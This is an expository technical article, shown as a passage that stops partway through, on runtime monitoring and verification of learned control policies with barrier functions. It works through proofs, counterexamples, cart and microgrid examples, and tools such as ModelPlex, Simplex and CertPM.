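# Runtime monitoring of learned control policies with barrier functions

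## Policies, unsafe sets and barrier functions

Runtime monitoring of a learned control policy means observing a machine while the policy controls it, and raising an alarm when the observations give reason to doubt that the machine will stay safe. A control policy is a rule that maps the state of a physical system to an action. For a drone, the state might consist of position, velocity and tilt, and the action might be a change in thrust. Engineers traditionally derive policies from a mathematical model of the system, but they increasingly train neural networks instead, because networks handle strongly non-linear tasks on which the classical methods struggle. However, nobody can tell by inspecting a trained network whether it will crash the drone in some rare situation.

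Barrier functions come from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, and can be used to prove that a system is safe without inspecting how its policy works inside. A barrier function assigns a number to every state. If it meets certain conditions, the system provably never enters the states that its designers have declared unsafe. The underlying mathematics dates from the 1940s, but training the barrier function as a second neural network alongside the policy is recent. A trained barrier function often fails to meet the conditions required for the proof, so a monitor can check the policy, the barrier function or both while the system runs.

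Researchers disagree about what the monitor should check. Some prove the barrier function correct before deployment and use the monitor only to check the assumptions of the proof. Others test the barrier conditions at each state the system visits, or over every state it could reach in the next few moments. The monitor can also treat the barrier function's correctness as a statistical hypothesis and accumulate evidence against it. These approaches differ in what the monitor can miss between two observations and in what we can conclude from an alarm or from a run without alarms. Understanding these differences requires a few definitions and one short proof.

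### The closed-loop system and its monitor

Let x be the state, a list of real numbers, and u the action. The physics of the system fixes how fast the state changes: dx/dt = f(x, u). A policy π picks the action from the state, u = π(x). Substituting one into the other gives the closed-loop system,

dx/dt = f(x, π(x)),

in which no free choice remains. If f and π are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that their outputs never change faster than some fixed multiple of the change in their inputs, each starting state leads to exactly one trajectory. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, work in this setting with f unknown: they can run the system, or a simulator of it, but have no equation to analyse. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, consider systems of the form f(x) +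 g(x)u, where the action enters linearly, and their monitor needs no access to the policy.

The designers then specify an initial set of states, from which the system may start, and an unsafe set, which it must never enter. The unsafe set contains, for instance, all states in which the drone touches another drone. The safety property is that no trajectory from the initial set reaches the unsafe set at any time t ≥ 0.

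Control theorists call a set of states forward invariant if no trajectory that starts in it ever leaves. One way to prove such a claim is to find a forward invariant set that contains every initial state and no unsafe state. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as safe with respect to a set if the set is forward invariant. It traces the notion of safety to Leslie Lamport, who introduced it in 1977 for computer programs.

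A runtime monitor observes a trajectory only at finitely many moments, as states x₀, x₁, …, xₙ, so it cannot detect what happens between them. Formally, it is a function from finite sequences of states to verdicts. Yu and colleagues use 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Henzinger and colleagues reverse this, using 1 when there is no violation.

### Refuting safety and confirming it

Even a monitor that observes every step is limited in what it can conclude, and this limit is unrelated to its sensors or computing power.

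Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave the standard formal definition of a safety property in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that have it. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. This means that when a run violates P, something bad happens at an identifiable point and nothing afterwards can undo it. "The system never enters the unsafe set" is a safety property because any run that violates it does so at a particular step, and the record up to that step is enough to establish the violation, whatever happens later.

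The definition does not cover runs that obey the property, which a monitor may be unable to confirm from a finite record. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give the monitor three verdicts. The verdict is false if no continuation of the observed sequence satisfies the property, true if every continuation does, and inconclusive otherwise. Suppose a monitor has recorded ten thousand safe states. The system could stay safe forever or become unsafe at the next state, so the verdict is inconclusive, and it would still be inconclusive after ten million safe states. A monitor for "always p", where p is any condition that can fail, can only output inconclusive until p first fails, and false from then on. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, notes that a violation of the requirement never to enter a bad state can be detected after finitely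 many observations, whereas confirming that the requirement holds would take infinitely many.

Other properties are harder to monitor than safety properties. Bauer credits Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks with the first formal account of monitorability. In their account, a property is monitorable after a given sequence of observations if some finite extension of the sequence would produce a definite verdict. Safety properties are always monitorable, because a violation remains possible until one occurs. "Every request eventually receives an answer" is not, because after any finite sequence, every request could still be answered or one could go unanswered forever. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 formulas from a catalogue of common software specifications, and 43 of the monitors could only output "inconclusive". The same limitation affects a control problem from Yu and colleagues,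 in which a drone must avoid collisions and converge on a destination. A monitor that observes only the states can detect a collision but never a failure to converge, because convergence is defined in the limit and not over any finite run.

The argument that a finite record cannot confirm safety depends on treating every continuation as possible, including physically impossible ones. This is the right assumption for a monitor with no information about the system, but Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019) object that some information is almost always available, such as a model left over from the design. If this information rules out every unsafe continuation, a finite record can confirm safety.

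When a barrier function's conditions hold, no trajectory that starts inside a certain region can become unsafe, so a single observation of a state in that region is enough to conclude that the system will stay safe. But the conditions are claims about infinitely many states. One state that violates them is enough to refute them, while checking finitely many states can't confirm them without further assumptions about how the functions behave between those states. Safety claims about a trajectory have the same asymmetry between refuting and confirming.

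### The three conditions and the invariance proof

Let B be a function of the state with a continuous derivative. Yu and colleagues state three conditions on it, for a given policy and a given unsafe set:

- the initial condition: B(x) ≥ 0 at every initial state;
- the separation condition: B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state;
- the flow condition: dB/dt + B ≥ 0 at every state where B(x) ≥ 0.

Here dB/dt is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. By the chain rule, it equals the gradient of B multiplied by the velocity f(x, π(x)), so it depends on the policy. The initial and separation conditions concern only B. The states where B is at least 0 form the certified set, and the flow condition limits how fast the system may approach the edge of that set. B may fall at a rate of up to 5 per unit of time where it is 5, up to 0.1 where it is 0.1, and not at all on the edge, where it is 0.

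The proof that this keeps the system safe takes a few lines, provided B is strictly positive at the start. Write b(t) for the value of B at time t along the trajectory, with b(0) > 0. As long as b is at least 0 the flow condition applies, so db/dt + b ≥ 0. Multiply both sides by e^t. The left side is now the derivative of the product e^t · b(t), which therefore never decreases, and comparing its value at time t with its value at time 0 gives

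b(t) ≥ b(0) · e^(−t).

The right side shrinks but is positive at every finite time. If b ever dropped below 0, it would first have to equal 0 at some time T, because b changes continuously. The flow condition holds up to T, so the inequality does too, and b(T) ≥ b(0) · e^(−T) > 0 contradicts b(T) = 0. B therefore stays positive along the trajectory for as long as the trajectory exists. By the separation condition, B is negative at every unsafe state, so the trajectory never reaches one.

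This argument proves forward invariance only for the set where B is greater than 0, which is the certified set without its edge.

### A counterexample at the edge

The initial condition stated above allows B to be exactly 0 at the start. The proof then fails because it is circular: it shows that b(t) ≥ 0 only while the flow condition applies, and the flow condition applies only while b(t) ≥ 0. The conclusion also fails in this case.

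A system can satisfy all three conditions and still enter the unsafe set. For example, suppose a system with one state variable starts at x = 0 and moves right at unit speed, dx/dt = 1. The unsafe set is all x ≥ 1, and B(x) = −x². The initial condition holds because B(0) = 0. Separation holds because B ≤ −1 wherever x ≥ 1. The flow condition applies only where B ≥ 0, which is true only at x = 0. At that point dB/dt = −2x = 0 and B = 0, so the sum is 0 and the condition holds. The system still reaches the unsafe set after one unit of time.

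The certified set is a single point, and B is flat there. At the instant the state leaves that point, B's rate of change is 0, just as it would be if the state had stayed. An instant later, B is negative and the flow condition no longer covers the state.

In 1942, Mitio Nagumo worked out which sets trajectories can stay in, in a German-language paper that Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. His basic theorem does not use a function B. From every point of a closed set, a trajectory can stay in the set for some time if and only if steps between points of the set can approximate the velocity at each point arbitrarily closely. The set containing only x = 0 fails this test because the system moves at speed 1, while the only movement possible within the set has speed 0. A condition on dB/dt is a convenient substitute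 for this geometric test, but it works only if B has a nonzero slope at the edge of the set, which shows the direction of exit.

There are several ways to close the gap. Ames and colleagues require the gradient of B to be nonzero everywhere on the edge, which rules out −x² because its gradient at 0 is 0. They also apply their condition over a larger domain that includes states outside the certified set. At x = 0.1, just outside the set, dB/dt + B is −0.2 − 0.01 = −0.21, which violates the condition. Another of Nagumo's theorems requires dB/dt > 0 wherever B is 0. The simplest fix, used in the proof above, is to require B > 0 at every initial state.

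Yu et al. and Henzinger et al. both write the initial condition with "at least 0", restrict the flow condition to the certified set, and add no requirement on the slope. Taken literally, their conditions admit the counterexample. The defect is small, since a positive margin at the start removes it and a trained network would exhibit it only if it were flat in exactly the wrong place. It still matters for a monitor, because one that tests the conditions as written would accept −x² at the start.

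### From Nagumo to control barrier functions

According to Ames and colleagues, Bony and Brezis rediscovered Nagumo's result around 1970, and researchers working to verify hybrid systems did so again in the 2000s. A hybrid system mixes continuous motion with sudden switches, as when the foot of a walking robot strikes the ground. For such systems, Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced the barrier certificate, the function of the state that gave the field its name, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*. The surface where this function is zero separates the unsafe region from all trajectories that start in the initial set. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* stresses that the method avoids computing the set of states the system can reach, which is usually the hard part for non-linear systems. It also gives a version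 for systems with random disturbances, which bounds the probability of reaching the unsafe set.

These early certificates were stricter than necessary. In the sign convention used here, they required that B never decrease, so a system at B = 5 could never move to B = 4, even though both may be safe. Ames and colleagues relax the requirement to dB/dt ≥ −α(B), where α is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The flow condition above is the special case α(B) = B. Ames and colleagues also show that if a policy keeps a closed and bounded set invariant, and the function that describes the set has a nonzero gradient on the set's edge, then that function satisfies the relaxed condition for some α, though not necessarily for α(B) = B.

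Much of this work is about designing actions. Its definition of a control barrier function requires only that at each state some available action meets the flow condition. A small optimisation then selects, from the actions that meet it, the one closest to what the original controller proposed. When nobody intends to override a learned policy at every step, the question is whether the policy's own action meets the condition. This question is narrower and harder to answer in advance.

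### A cart and a wall

A cart at distance d from a wall rolls towards it at speed v, and its brakes can decelerate it at a rate of at most a. The unsafe states are those in which the cart touches the wall while still moving, so d = 0 and v > 0.

The distance alone makes a poor barrier function. At d = 1 m a slow cart is safe and a fast one is beyond help, yet both have the same d. Ames and colleagues describe a general recipe for such cases. Choose an evasive manoeuvre, here full braking; follow it in imagination from the present state; and let B be the smallest margin that occurs along the way. A cart that brakes fully from speed v stops after v/a seconds and covers v²/(2a) on the way, and its distance from the wall is smallest when it has stopped. So

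B = d − v²/(2a).

B is the number of metres that would remain between the cart and the wall if full braking began now. It is negative whenever the cart touches the wall at positive speed, as the separation condition requires. B always increases with d, so its gradient is never zero and the problem with −x² cannot arise.

Whether the flow condition holds depends on the policy. If the cart slows at a rate u between 0 and a, then dB/dt = −v(1 − u/a). Under full braking (u = a) this is 0, because the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate.

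Let a = 4 m/s², v = 8 m/s and d = 10 m. The braking distance is 64/8 = 8 m, so B = 2. Suppose the policy sets u = 0, so the cart coasts. Then dB/dt = −8 and dB/dt + B = −8 + 2 = −6, so the flow condition fails immediately. B reaches 0 after 0.25 s, when the cart is 8 m from the wall. Full braking from that point would stop the cart exactly at the wall, but braking any later would not prevent a collision. If the cart keeps coasting, it hits the wall at 1.25 s.

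In this example, a barrier function can let a monitor give a warning before the crash. A monitor that checks only the unsafe set reports the crash when it happens. One that checks the sign of B can report at 0.25 s, one second earlier, but that is the last instant at which the brakes could help. The flow condition fails at the start, so a monitor that checks it can report 0.25 s before that last instant.

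A policy can meet the condition without braking fully. At the starting state, the condition is −8(1 − u/4) + 2 ≥ 0, that is, u ≥ 3 m/s². If a policy always brakes just enough to make the inequality an equality, B exactly equals the bound from the invariance proof, 2e^(−t). B is then about 0.74 m after one second and 0.27 m after two, and the system approaches the wall without hitting it.

Two features of the cart example also hold for far more complicated systems. First, a barrier function is valid only with respect to a particular policy. B is a sound certificate for a policy that brakes fully from the start, but not for one that coasts. Second, the failure at time 0 is partly a matter of convention. The flow condition adds B, in metres, to its rate of change, in metres per second, so it implicitly multiplies B by a rate of one per second. If the designers had chosen α(B) = 4B, the sum at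 the start would have been −8 + 8 = 0, and coasting would have been permissible at that instant, though not a moment later. A breach of the flow condition therefore means that the system is approaching the edge faster than the chosen limit allows, which is a reason for concern but not yet a crash.

### Training a policy and a barrier function together

For the cart, a formula for B follows from school physics. For a drone among a thousand others no one has such a formula, and so researchers let an optimiser look for one. Yu and colleagues describe the usual scheme. Two neural networks, one for the policy and one for B, share a single loss function, a number that training tries to make small. It has one term for each barrier condition, and each term is an average over sampled states:

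- over sampled initial states, the average of max(−B, 0);
- over sampled unsafe states, the average of max(B, 0);
- over sampled states for the flow condition, the average of max(−dB/dt − B, 0).

Each state adds to the loss the amount by which it violates its condition, or zero if it meets the condition. Since the dynamics are unknown, the training program estimates dB/dt by running the system for a short interval and measuring how much B changes. This flow term depends on both networks, so the optimiser can lower it by changing B or by changing how the policy moves the system. This steers the policy towards behaviour for which a barrier function exists.

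The result is not guaranteed to be a barrier function, because the loss covers only the sampled states, while the conditions apply to a continuum of states. Sampling more densely does not solve this in high dimensions. As Henzinger and colleagues point out, the number of grid points needed to cover a state space to a given precision grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Averaging can also hide a large violation. An average loss of 0.001 over a thousand states could come from a violation of size 1 at one state, and that may be the state in which the drone meets its obstacle.

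With the terms as written, even zero loss on every state would not guarantee that B is a valid barrier function. Setting B to 0 everywhere makes all three terms zero for any policy, but it certifies nothing because separation requires B to be strictly negative on the unsafe set. A small positive margin inside each term excludes this solution. The margin on the initial states also gives the strict positivity required for the invariance proof, at least at the sampled states.

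A trained policy and barrier function can fall far short of the conditions they are meant to satisfy, as they did in a drone benchmark that Yu and colleagues adopted from earlier work. The policy steers one delivery drone through a city in which 1,024 other drones fly fixed routes. The policy and barrier function were trained jointly with SABLAS, a method by Qin, Sun and Fan that Yu and colleagues regard as state of the art. Averaged over 50 runs, the drone was outside the unsafe set 93.99% of the time and inside the certified set 87.03% of the time, but the flow condition held only 45.38% of the time.

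The learned B violated the barrier conditions for more than half of the flight, but for most of that time the drone was not in collision. B was a bad certificate for a mediocre policy. Violating the conditions invalidates the proof of safety without showing whether the policy is dangerous.

The direct remedy is to check the trained function over the whole state space before relying on it. In the standard loop, which Henzinger and colleagues describe, a learner produces a policy and a certificate, and a verifier searches for a state that violates a condition. Any such state is added to the training data, and the loop repeats until the verifier finds no violation or time runs out.

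## Proving the certificate before deployment and monitoring what the proof assumes

When the verifier in this loop finishes without finding a violation, the barrier function is valid, and the invariance proof covers every trajectory that starts in the initial set. A finite record of safe states can't guarantee this. If the policy fails only in some rare situation, the record won't show the fault until the machine is in that situation, when it may be too late to brake. This is the main reason to verify the barrier conditions before deployment, when the only loss from a failed check is computing time.

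Even with a proof, a monitor is useful because the proof applies to a model. Engineers prove a property of dx/dt = f(x, π(x)) for one particular f, but the real machine may have worn brakes or carry a heavier load. Recorded states are good evidence of such differences, because the monitor can compare each change in state with what the model allows. Sometimes nobody can prove anything about the learned policy. The monitor can then switch to a simpler controller that does have a proof, before the system leaves the region where that proof applies.

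### Searching for a counterexample

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that searches for variable values that make a logical formula true, or proves that there are none. To verify a barrier condition, engineers use the solver to search for a state that violates it. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the condition holds at infinitely many states without the solver having tested them individually.

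Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) distinguish four outcomes of such a query in *LLM2Cert*. "Unsat" means no violating state exists, which proves the condition. "Sat" comes with a violating state, which refutes it. "δ-sat" means the solver found a solution only to a slightly loosened version of the query, so the condition remains open. The fourth outcome is a timeout. In their system, a language model proposes a barrier function and a policy, both as formulas. A second language-model agent writes proofs for the conditions that the solvers leave open, using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

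One of their examples has two state variables. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin, and the unsafe set is a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed B = 1 − x₁² − x₂² and a policy that pushes both variables towards 0. B is at least 0.64 on the initial set and negative on the unsafe disc, so what remains is to show that dB/dt > 0 wherever B = 0, which is the strict condition from Nagumo's theorem. With this policy,

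dB/dt = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (x₁²/5 − 7/5)x₁x₂ + (2/5)(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

Only one of the four available solvers accepts a cosine over an unbounded state space, and it timed out after 30 seconds. Lean accepted a short proof on the third attempt. Where B = 0, the state lies on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1, so neither square exceeds 1 and the first two terms are at least x₁² and x₂², which add up to 1. In absolute value, x₁x₂ is at most 1/2 and its coefficient is at most 7/5, so the third term is at least −7/10. The last term is never negative, so the sum is at least 1 − 7/10 = 3/10 on the whole circle.

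On a benchmark of 105 systems covering both stability and safety problems, the combination of solvers and Lean verified 81. When given those 81 finished certificates, the solvers alone verified 58 with 30 seconds per condition and only 59 with 900 seconds. All of their failures were on systems with non-polynomial terms such as sines and exponentials, where they verified 18 of 40. This suggests that solvers may also struggle with neural barrier functions, since a network with a smooth activation function such as tanh consists largely of non-polynomial terms.

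Cao and colleagues also rechecked the output of five earlier tools. Those tools had verified 19 of the 51 systems they could handle, but under their own conditions, some of which exclude a neighbourhood of the origin or accept δ-sat as success. Under the exact conditions, only 11 of the 19 certificates passed. Four others failed, and the remaining four returned δ-sat, so they may still be valid. Anyone who plans to monitor only a proof's assumptions therefore first has to find out what the tool proved.

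### Bounding a network over whole regions

Verifying a property of a neural network over a set of inputs is NP-hard, a result *BaB-prob* (2025) credits to Katz and colleagues. All known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. Linear bound propagation avoids this by giving up exactness. For a small region of states, it computes one linear function that lies below the network's output everywhere in the region and another that lies above it.

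The method works through the network layer by layer. If a neuron outputs max(0, y) and its input y lies between −1 and 3 for all states in the region, its output is never below 0 and never above the line 0.75(y + 1), which meets it at both ends of the interval. These bounds are loose in the middle. At y = 0, for example, the neuron outputs 0 but the upper line gives 0.75. If we split the interval at 0, the neuron is linear on each part and the bounds become exact. The next layer takes these bounds as its input, and so on up to B.

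The flow condition also involves the gradient of B multiplied by the system's velocity. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues extended the method to gradients in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025). They bound the velocity by a first-order Taylor expansion with a limit on its error. To bound the product, they use the fact that if p ≥ p₀ and q ≥ q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, so pq ≥ p₀q + pq₀ − p₀q₀, which is linear in p and q. This gives a linear lower bound on dB/dt + B. A linear function takes its smallest value at a corner of the region, so if the bound is non-negative at every corner, the condition holds throughout the region. The opposite bounds can prove that a violation exists. If neither check is conclusive, the program splits the region along its longest edge and repeats the checks on both halves.

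Vertovec and colleagues tested this on six systems with two to four state variables, using one consumer graphics card. Verifying two networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for the SMT solver dReal. The largest network, with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, took 145 seconds to verify, and dReal timed out on it. The hardest case took 36 minutes and more than three million regions, so verification can be slow even for systems with few state variables.

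For the two systems that have a control input, the proof shows only that a suitable action exists at every certified state, not that a learned policy chooses it. To certify the policy, the verifier would have to replace the best available action with π(x), as Cao and colleagues do with policies simple enough to write as formulas.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) computes the bounds during training. Its loss encloses whole sets of states instead of sampling individual ones, and penalises the worst value that B or its rate of change could take in each set. With a small positive margin added, a loss of zero proves the certificate valid, so no separate verifier is needed.

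They tested this on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, none of which contains anything like a neural policy that flies a drone. Training succeeded from all ten random starting points on every system, and the average time per system ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. On a linear system with eight variables, training took 1.0 second, compared with 47.7 seconds for FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and verification. On the system that took 19 seconds, FOSSIL needed only 0.1 seconds. The networks had at most ten neurons per layer, and larger ones did not train reliably. On a linear system with four variables, the single-layer network always succeeded, while the deepest one succeeded in 30 to 50% of runs.

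### Verification without a formula for the dynamics

The methods so far require a formula for f, or at least reliable bounds on it. Yu and colleagues had only a simulator for their drones, so none of these methods would apply directly. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, show that a structural property of the system can replace the formula. They consider discrete-time systems that are monotone, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable at the next step.

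Every state in a box lies below the box's upper corner, so in such a system every successor lies below the corner's successor. If B is also monotone, with high values marking danger (the reverse of the sign convention used here), then the value of B at the corner's successor is an upper bound on B at the successors of all states in the box. A single simulator query therefore replaces a check of infinitely many states.

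Alavi and colleagues certified a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators, laid out like a power grid, in 787 seconds using 13,666 queries. A traffic model with 1,000 states took 542 seconds. Two competing methods, also sample-based, succeeded on a population model with two state variables, but neither converged within 12 hours with three. The method from Alavi and colleagues can also train a policy along with B, and the proof then applies to that policy.

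The restriction is severe, though. Someone must know that the system is monotone, and raising any variable of an unsafe state must leave the state unsafe. Traffic density above a threshold meets the second condition, but an obstacle in a drone's path does not, because increasing the drone's position coordinate far enough puts it past the obstacle. Alavi and colleagues point out that one can embed any system in a larger monotone one by separating the interactions in which variables reinforce each other from those in which they compete. But this requires knowing the interactions, and someone with only a simulator may not know them.

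### ModelPlex

Even a complete proof does not show that the machine behaves like the model. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) assume that any model must deviate from reality, and derive the runtime check from the verified model itself. They describe the system as a loop in which the controller chooses an action and the physics then runs for a limited time. The offline proof, as formulated in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), establishes that if the initial assumptions hold, the system is safe after any number of passes through the loop.

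The monitor needs to check only one pass at a time, by testing whether some run of the loop body leads from the previous state to the current one. Because the loop body contains differential equations, ModelPlex simplifies this test in steps, each with its own proof, until only arithmetic conditions on the two states remain. An on-board computer can evaluate those conditions. If they have held after every pass so far, the machine has done only what the model permits, and the safety proof covers its behavior up to the present.

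Such a check can detect that the cart is braking less than modelled. Suppose that in the model, full braking slows the cart by at least 4 m/s², and the cart starts braking fully at 8 m/s, 10 m from the wall. After 0.1 seconds its speed should be at most 7.6 m/s, but the monitor measures 7.8 m/s because the rails are wet and the brakes achieve only 2 m/s². The barrier function B = d − v²/(2a), with the modelled a = 4 m/s², is still about 1.6, which implies that the cart will stop 1.6 m short of the wall. It actually needs more than 15 m to stop and has about 9 m. A monitor that checks only the sign of B would raise no alarm yet, but one that also compares the measured speed with the model would detect the mismatch after the first pass.

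The conditions need to include only the features of the model that the proof depends on. Here that is the minimum braking force, so a cart that brakes harder than expected would not trigger an alarm. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) also contrasts these ModelPlex monitors with those of the older Simplex architecture, which check only the controller's decisions. ModelPlex monitors also check the physics and come with a correctness proof. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues later extended the chain of proofs to the program that runs on the machine. In their work, summarised in *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, one proof assistant handles the safety of the model and another handles the rounding of numbers.

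Like any test on a finite record, the check can show that the machine has departed from the model but not that it will keep matching it. The check may also detect a departure too late, as with the cart on wet rails, which by then will hit the wall whatever the controller does.

### Simplex with a barrier function

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, requires no proof about the learned policy. It combines an advanced controller, which may be a neural network, with a simpler baseline controller and a decision module that chooses between them. Engineers prove only that the baseline controller is safe when it takes over from a suitable state. The decision module must switch to the baseline while the system is still in such a state.

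*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) uses a barrier function B to certify the baseline controller, which can therefore keep the system safe from any state where B is positive. An earlier barrier-based design computed, at every decision, all the states the system could reach before the next one. Damare and colleagues replaced this computationally intensive step with the evaluation of a polynomial.

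In each control period of length η, the neural controller proposes an action u, and the decision module determines in four steps whether to apply it.

1. Predict B at the end of the period. The model gives the first n time derivatives of B under action u, by the chain rule, and these give the Taylor polynomial B̂ = B + ηB′ + η²B″/2! + … + ηⁿB⁽ⁿ⁾/n!.
2. Bound the error. By Taylor's theorem, the true value differs from B̂ by ηⁿ⁺¹/(n+1)! times the next derivative, taken at some unknown moment during the period. The designers therefore use the largest size this derivative has anywhere in the admissible region, a box of states set by the physical limits of the system. The resulting bound is λ.
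3. Shrink the admissible region. The bound λ is valid only if the state stays in the box for the whole period. The designers calculate how far each variable could move in one period, at its highest possible rate, and move the walls of the box inwards by that distance.
4. Switch to the baseline controller if B̂ − λ ≤ 0 or if the current state lies outside the shrunken box. Otherwise apply u.

Suppose the system starts a period with B > 0 and the rule does not switch. The state is inside the shrunken box, so it can't leave the original box before the period ends, and the error is at most λ. The true value of B at the end of the period is therefore at least B̂ − λ, which is positive. The same reasoning applies to the next period, so B is positive at every decision. If the rule does switch, the baseline controller takes over at a state where B is positive, and B stays positive from then on by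 the invariance proof. The argument doesn't depend on how the neural network chose u, so the engineers can retrain or replace the network without a new proof.

In their proof, Damare and colleagues treat B̂ − λ as a lower bound on B throughout each control period, but it bounds B only at the end. Let s be the fraction of the period that has passed, and suppose B follows 1 − 6s + 6s². A second-order Taylor polynomial reproduces this with no error and predicts B = 1 at the end, so the rule does not switch, even though B is −0.5 halfway through. Using the polynomial's smallest value over the whole period fixes this, since λ also bounds the error at every earlier moment. The proof needs this correction, although it will rarely matter with a control period of a few milliseconds.

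To apply the rule to the cart, we use full braking as the baseline controller and a learned policy that lets the cart coast at 8 m/s, starting 10 m from the wall. B starts at 2 and falls by 0.8 in each control period of 0.1 seconds. While the cart coasts, the higher derivatives of B are 0, so λ = 0. The prediction is 1.2 at the start and 0.4 after 0.1 seconds, so the cart keeps coasting. At 0.2 seconds, B is 0.4 and the prediction is −0.4, so the baseline controller takes over and the cart stops 0.4 m from the wall.

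The coasting policy violated the flow condition from the start, and the decision module let it continue for two periods. This was safe because only the baseline controller has to satisfy the flow condition. For the learned policy, the rule requires only that B still be positive when the next decision is due.

### The microgrid experiments

Damare and colleagues applied the rule to a microgrid, a small electricity network with its own generators. The neural controller sets the voltage of a solar installation, and the voltage must stay within 3% of 0.48 kV. The controller has four hidden layers of 128 neurons and learned by trial and error over a million simulated steps. The baseline is a conventional voltage controller, and its barrier function is a polynomial with 41 to 92 terms, depending on which generators are connected. The control period was 3.2 milliseconds, and the experiments ran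 on an industrial power system simulator.

The neural controller was worth protecting because it was faster than the baseline in all three configurations. With only the solar installation connected, it brought the voltage close to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the baseline. The rule never switched during these runs, so the protection did not reduce performance in ordinary operation.

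To measure how early the rule switches to the baseline controller, Damare and colleagues replaced the neural controller with one that keeps raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the rule switched after 127.4 control periods on average, and the voltage would otherwise have crossed the limit after 130.2. The switch therefore came about three periods, or nine milliseconds, before the violation, with the voltage about 0.5% below the limit. This leaves the neural controller almost the whole safe range, and the baseline controller still has enough time to act, but only because electronics can correct a voltage within milliseconds.

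They then attacked the neural controller with an algorithm that used the trained networks' gradients to search for states in which a small change makes the controller output a dangerous action. Starting from 100,000 initial states, it found 8, 6 and 5 such states in the three configurations. In simulation, all 19 led to a voltage violation when the neural controller acted alone, and none did when the decision module could switch. Nineteen cases are few, but the safety argument does not rest on them. They mainly show that a controller that had behaved perfectly in 100 random runs still had dangerous faults, and that the decision module prevented the resulting violations without any information about those faults.

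A second rule returns control to the neural network once B is large compared with its rate of change, so that another switch is unlikely for the next m periods. This rule is a heuristic, and safety does not depend on it. In the configuration with only the solar installation, the baseline held control for an average of 7 periods with m = 2 and 16 with m = 4. The network was retrained during these intervals. It then handled all 19 states safely with m = 3 or 4, but some of them still led to violations with m = 2.

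### What the approach costs

The guarantee depends on an accurate model. The bound λ covers the error from cutting off the Taylor series, but not the difference between the model and the physical system. In the microgrid work, the designers could measure this difference because they derived B and λ from a simplified model and ran the experiments on a more realistic simulator. With only the solar installation connected, the two disagreed by at most 0.0004 kV. The average switch came 0.0023 kV below the limit, about six times the largest disagreement, so the error was harmless there. With a less accurate model, the designers would also have to subtract a bound on the model error and justify that bound. Alternatively, a ModelPlex-style check could test the model at each step.

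The approach also requires a fallback controller that has been proven safe. Power engineers already had one, and a cart can brake. The delivery drone that Yu and colleagues studied has no obvious equivalent. If it stops in mid-air, another drone may hit it. A safe fallback would have to keep avoiding other drones indefinitely, and proving that a controller does so may be as hard as proving it for the learned policy.

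The learned policy can use only those states from which the certificate shows that the fallback can recover. If the cart's baseline controller brakes at 2 m/s² instead of 4, it needs 16 m to stop from 8 m/s, and the decision module must intervene 8 m sooner, even if the learned policy would have braked hard and in time. A longer control period also forces the module to intervene sooner. With decisions every 0.5 seconds, the coasting cart would lose 4 m of margin before the next decision, so the module would have to switch to the baseline controller at once, while the cart still has 2 m to spare.

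## Checking the certificate at the states the policy visits

Yu and colleagues have neither a formula for the delivery drone's dynamics nor a proven fallback controller, so they cannot prove the drone safe in advance. But a monitor can still compute B at each state the drone visits and check the barrier conditions there.

Yu and colleagues check the conditions as well as the unsafe set because the conditions often fail first, as they did for the coasting cart. Certificates also help a monitor check convergence, which it can't do from the states alone. They use a Lyapunov function to show that the drone converges on its destination. This function is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere, and falls along every trajectory, so a monitor can detect a violation by comparing its values at two consecutive observations and finding that it has risen.

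### The verdicts of CertPM

The first of their two monitors is the Certificate Policy Monitor (CertPM). For a safety property, it raises an alarm at an observed state xₙ in four cases:

1. xₙ is in the unsafe set. This is a violation of the safety property itself.
2. xₙ is an initial state and B(xₙ) < 0, which violates the initial condition.
3. B(xₙ) < 0, which Yu and colleagues count as a violation of the separation condition.
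4. B(xₙ) ≥ 0, but the estimated rate of change of B plus B(xₙ) is negative, which violates the flow condition.

The first three checks need only the current state. The fourth needs dB/dt, and the chain rule is no help without f, so CertPM uses the finite difference between two consecutive observations:

dB/dt ≈ (B(xₙ₊₁) − B(xₙ)) / (tₙ₊₁ − tₙ).

The monitor therefore can't check the flow condition at xₙ until xₙ₊₁ arrives, so each check is one sample late. The estimate's error shrinks in proportion to the sampling interval.

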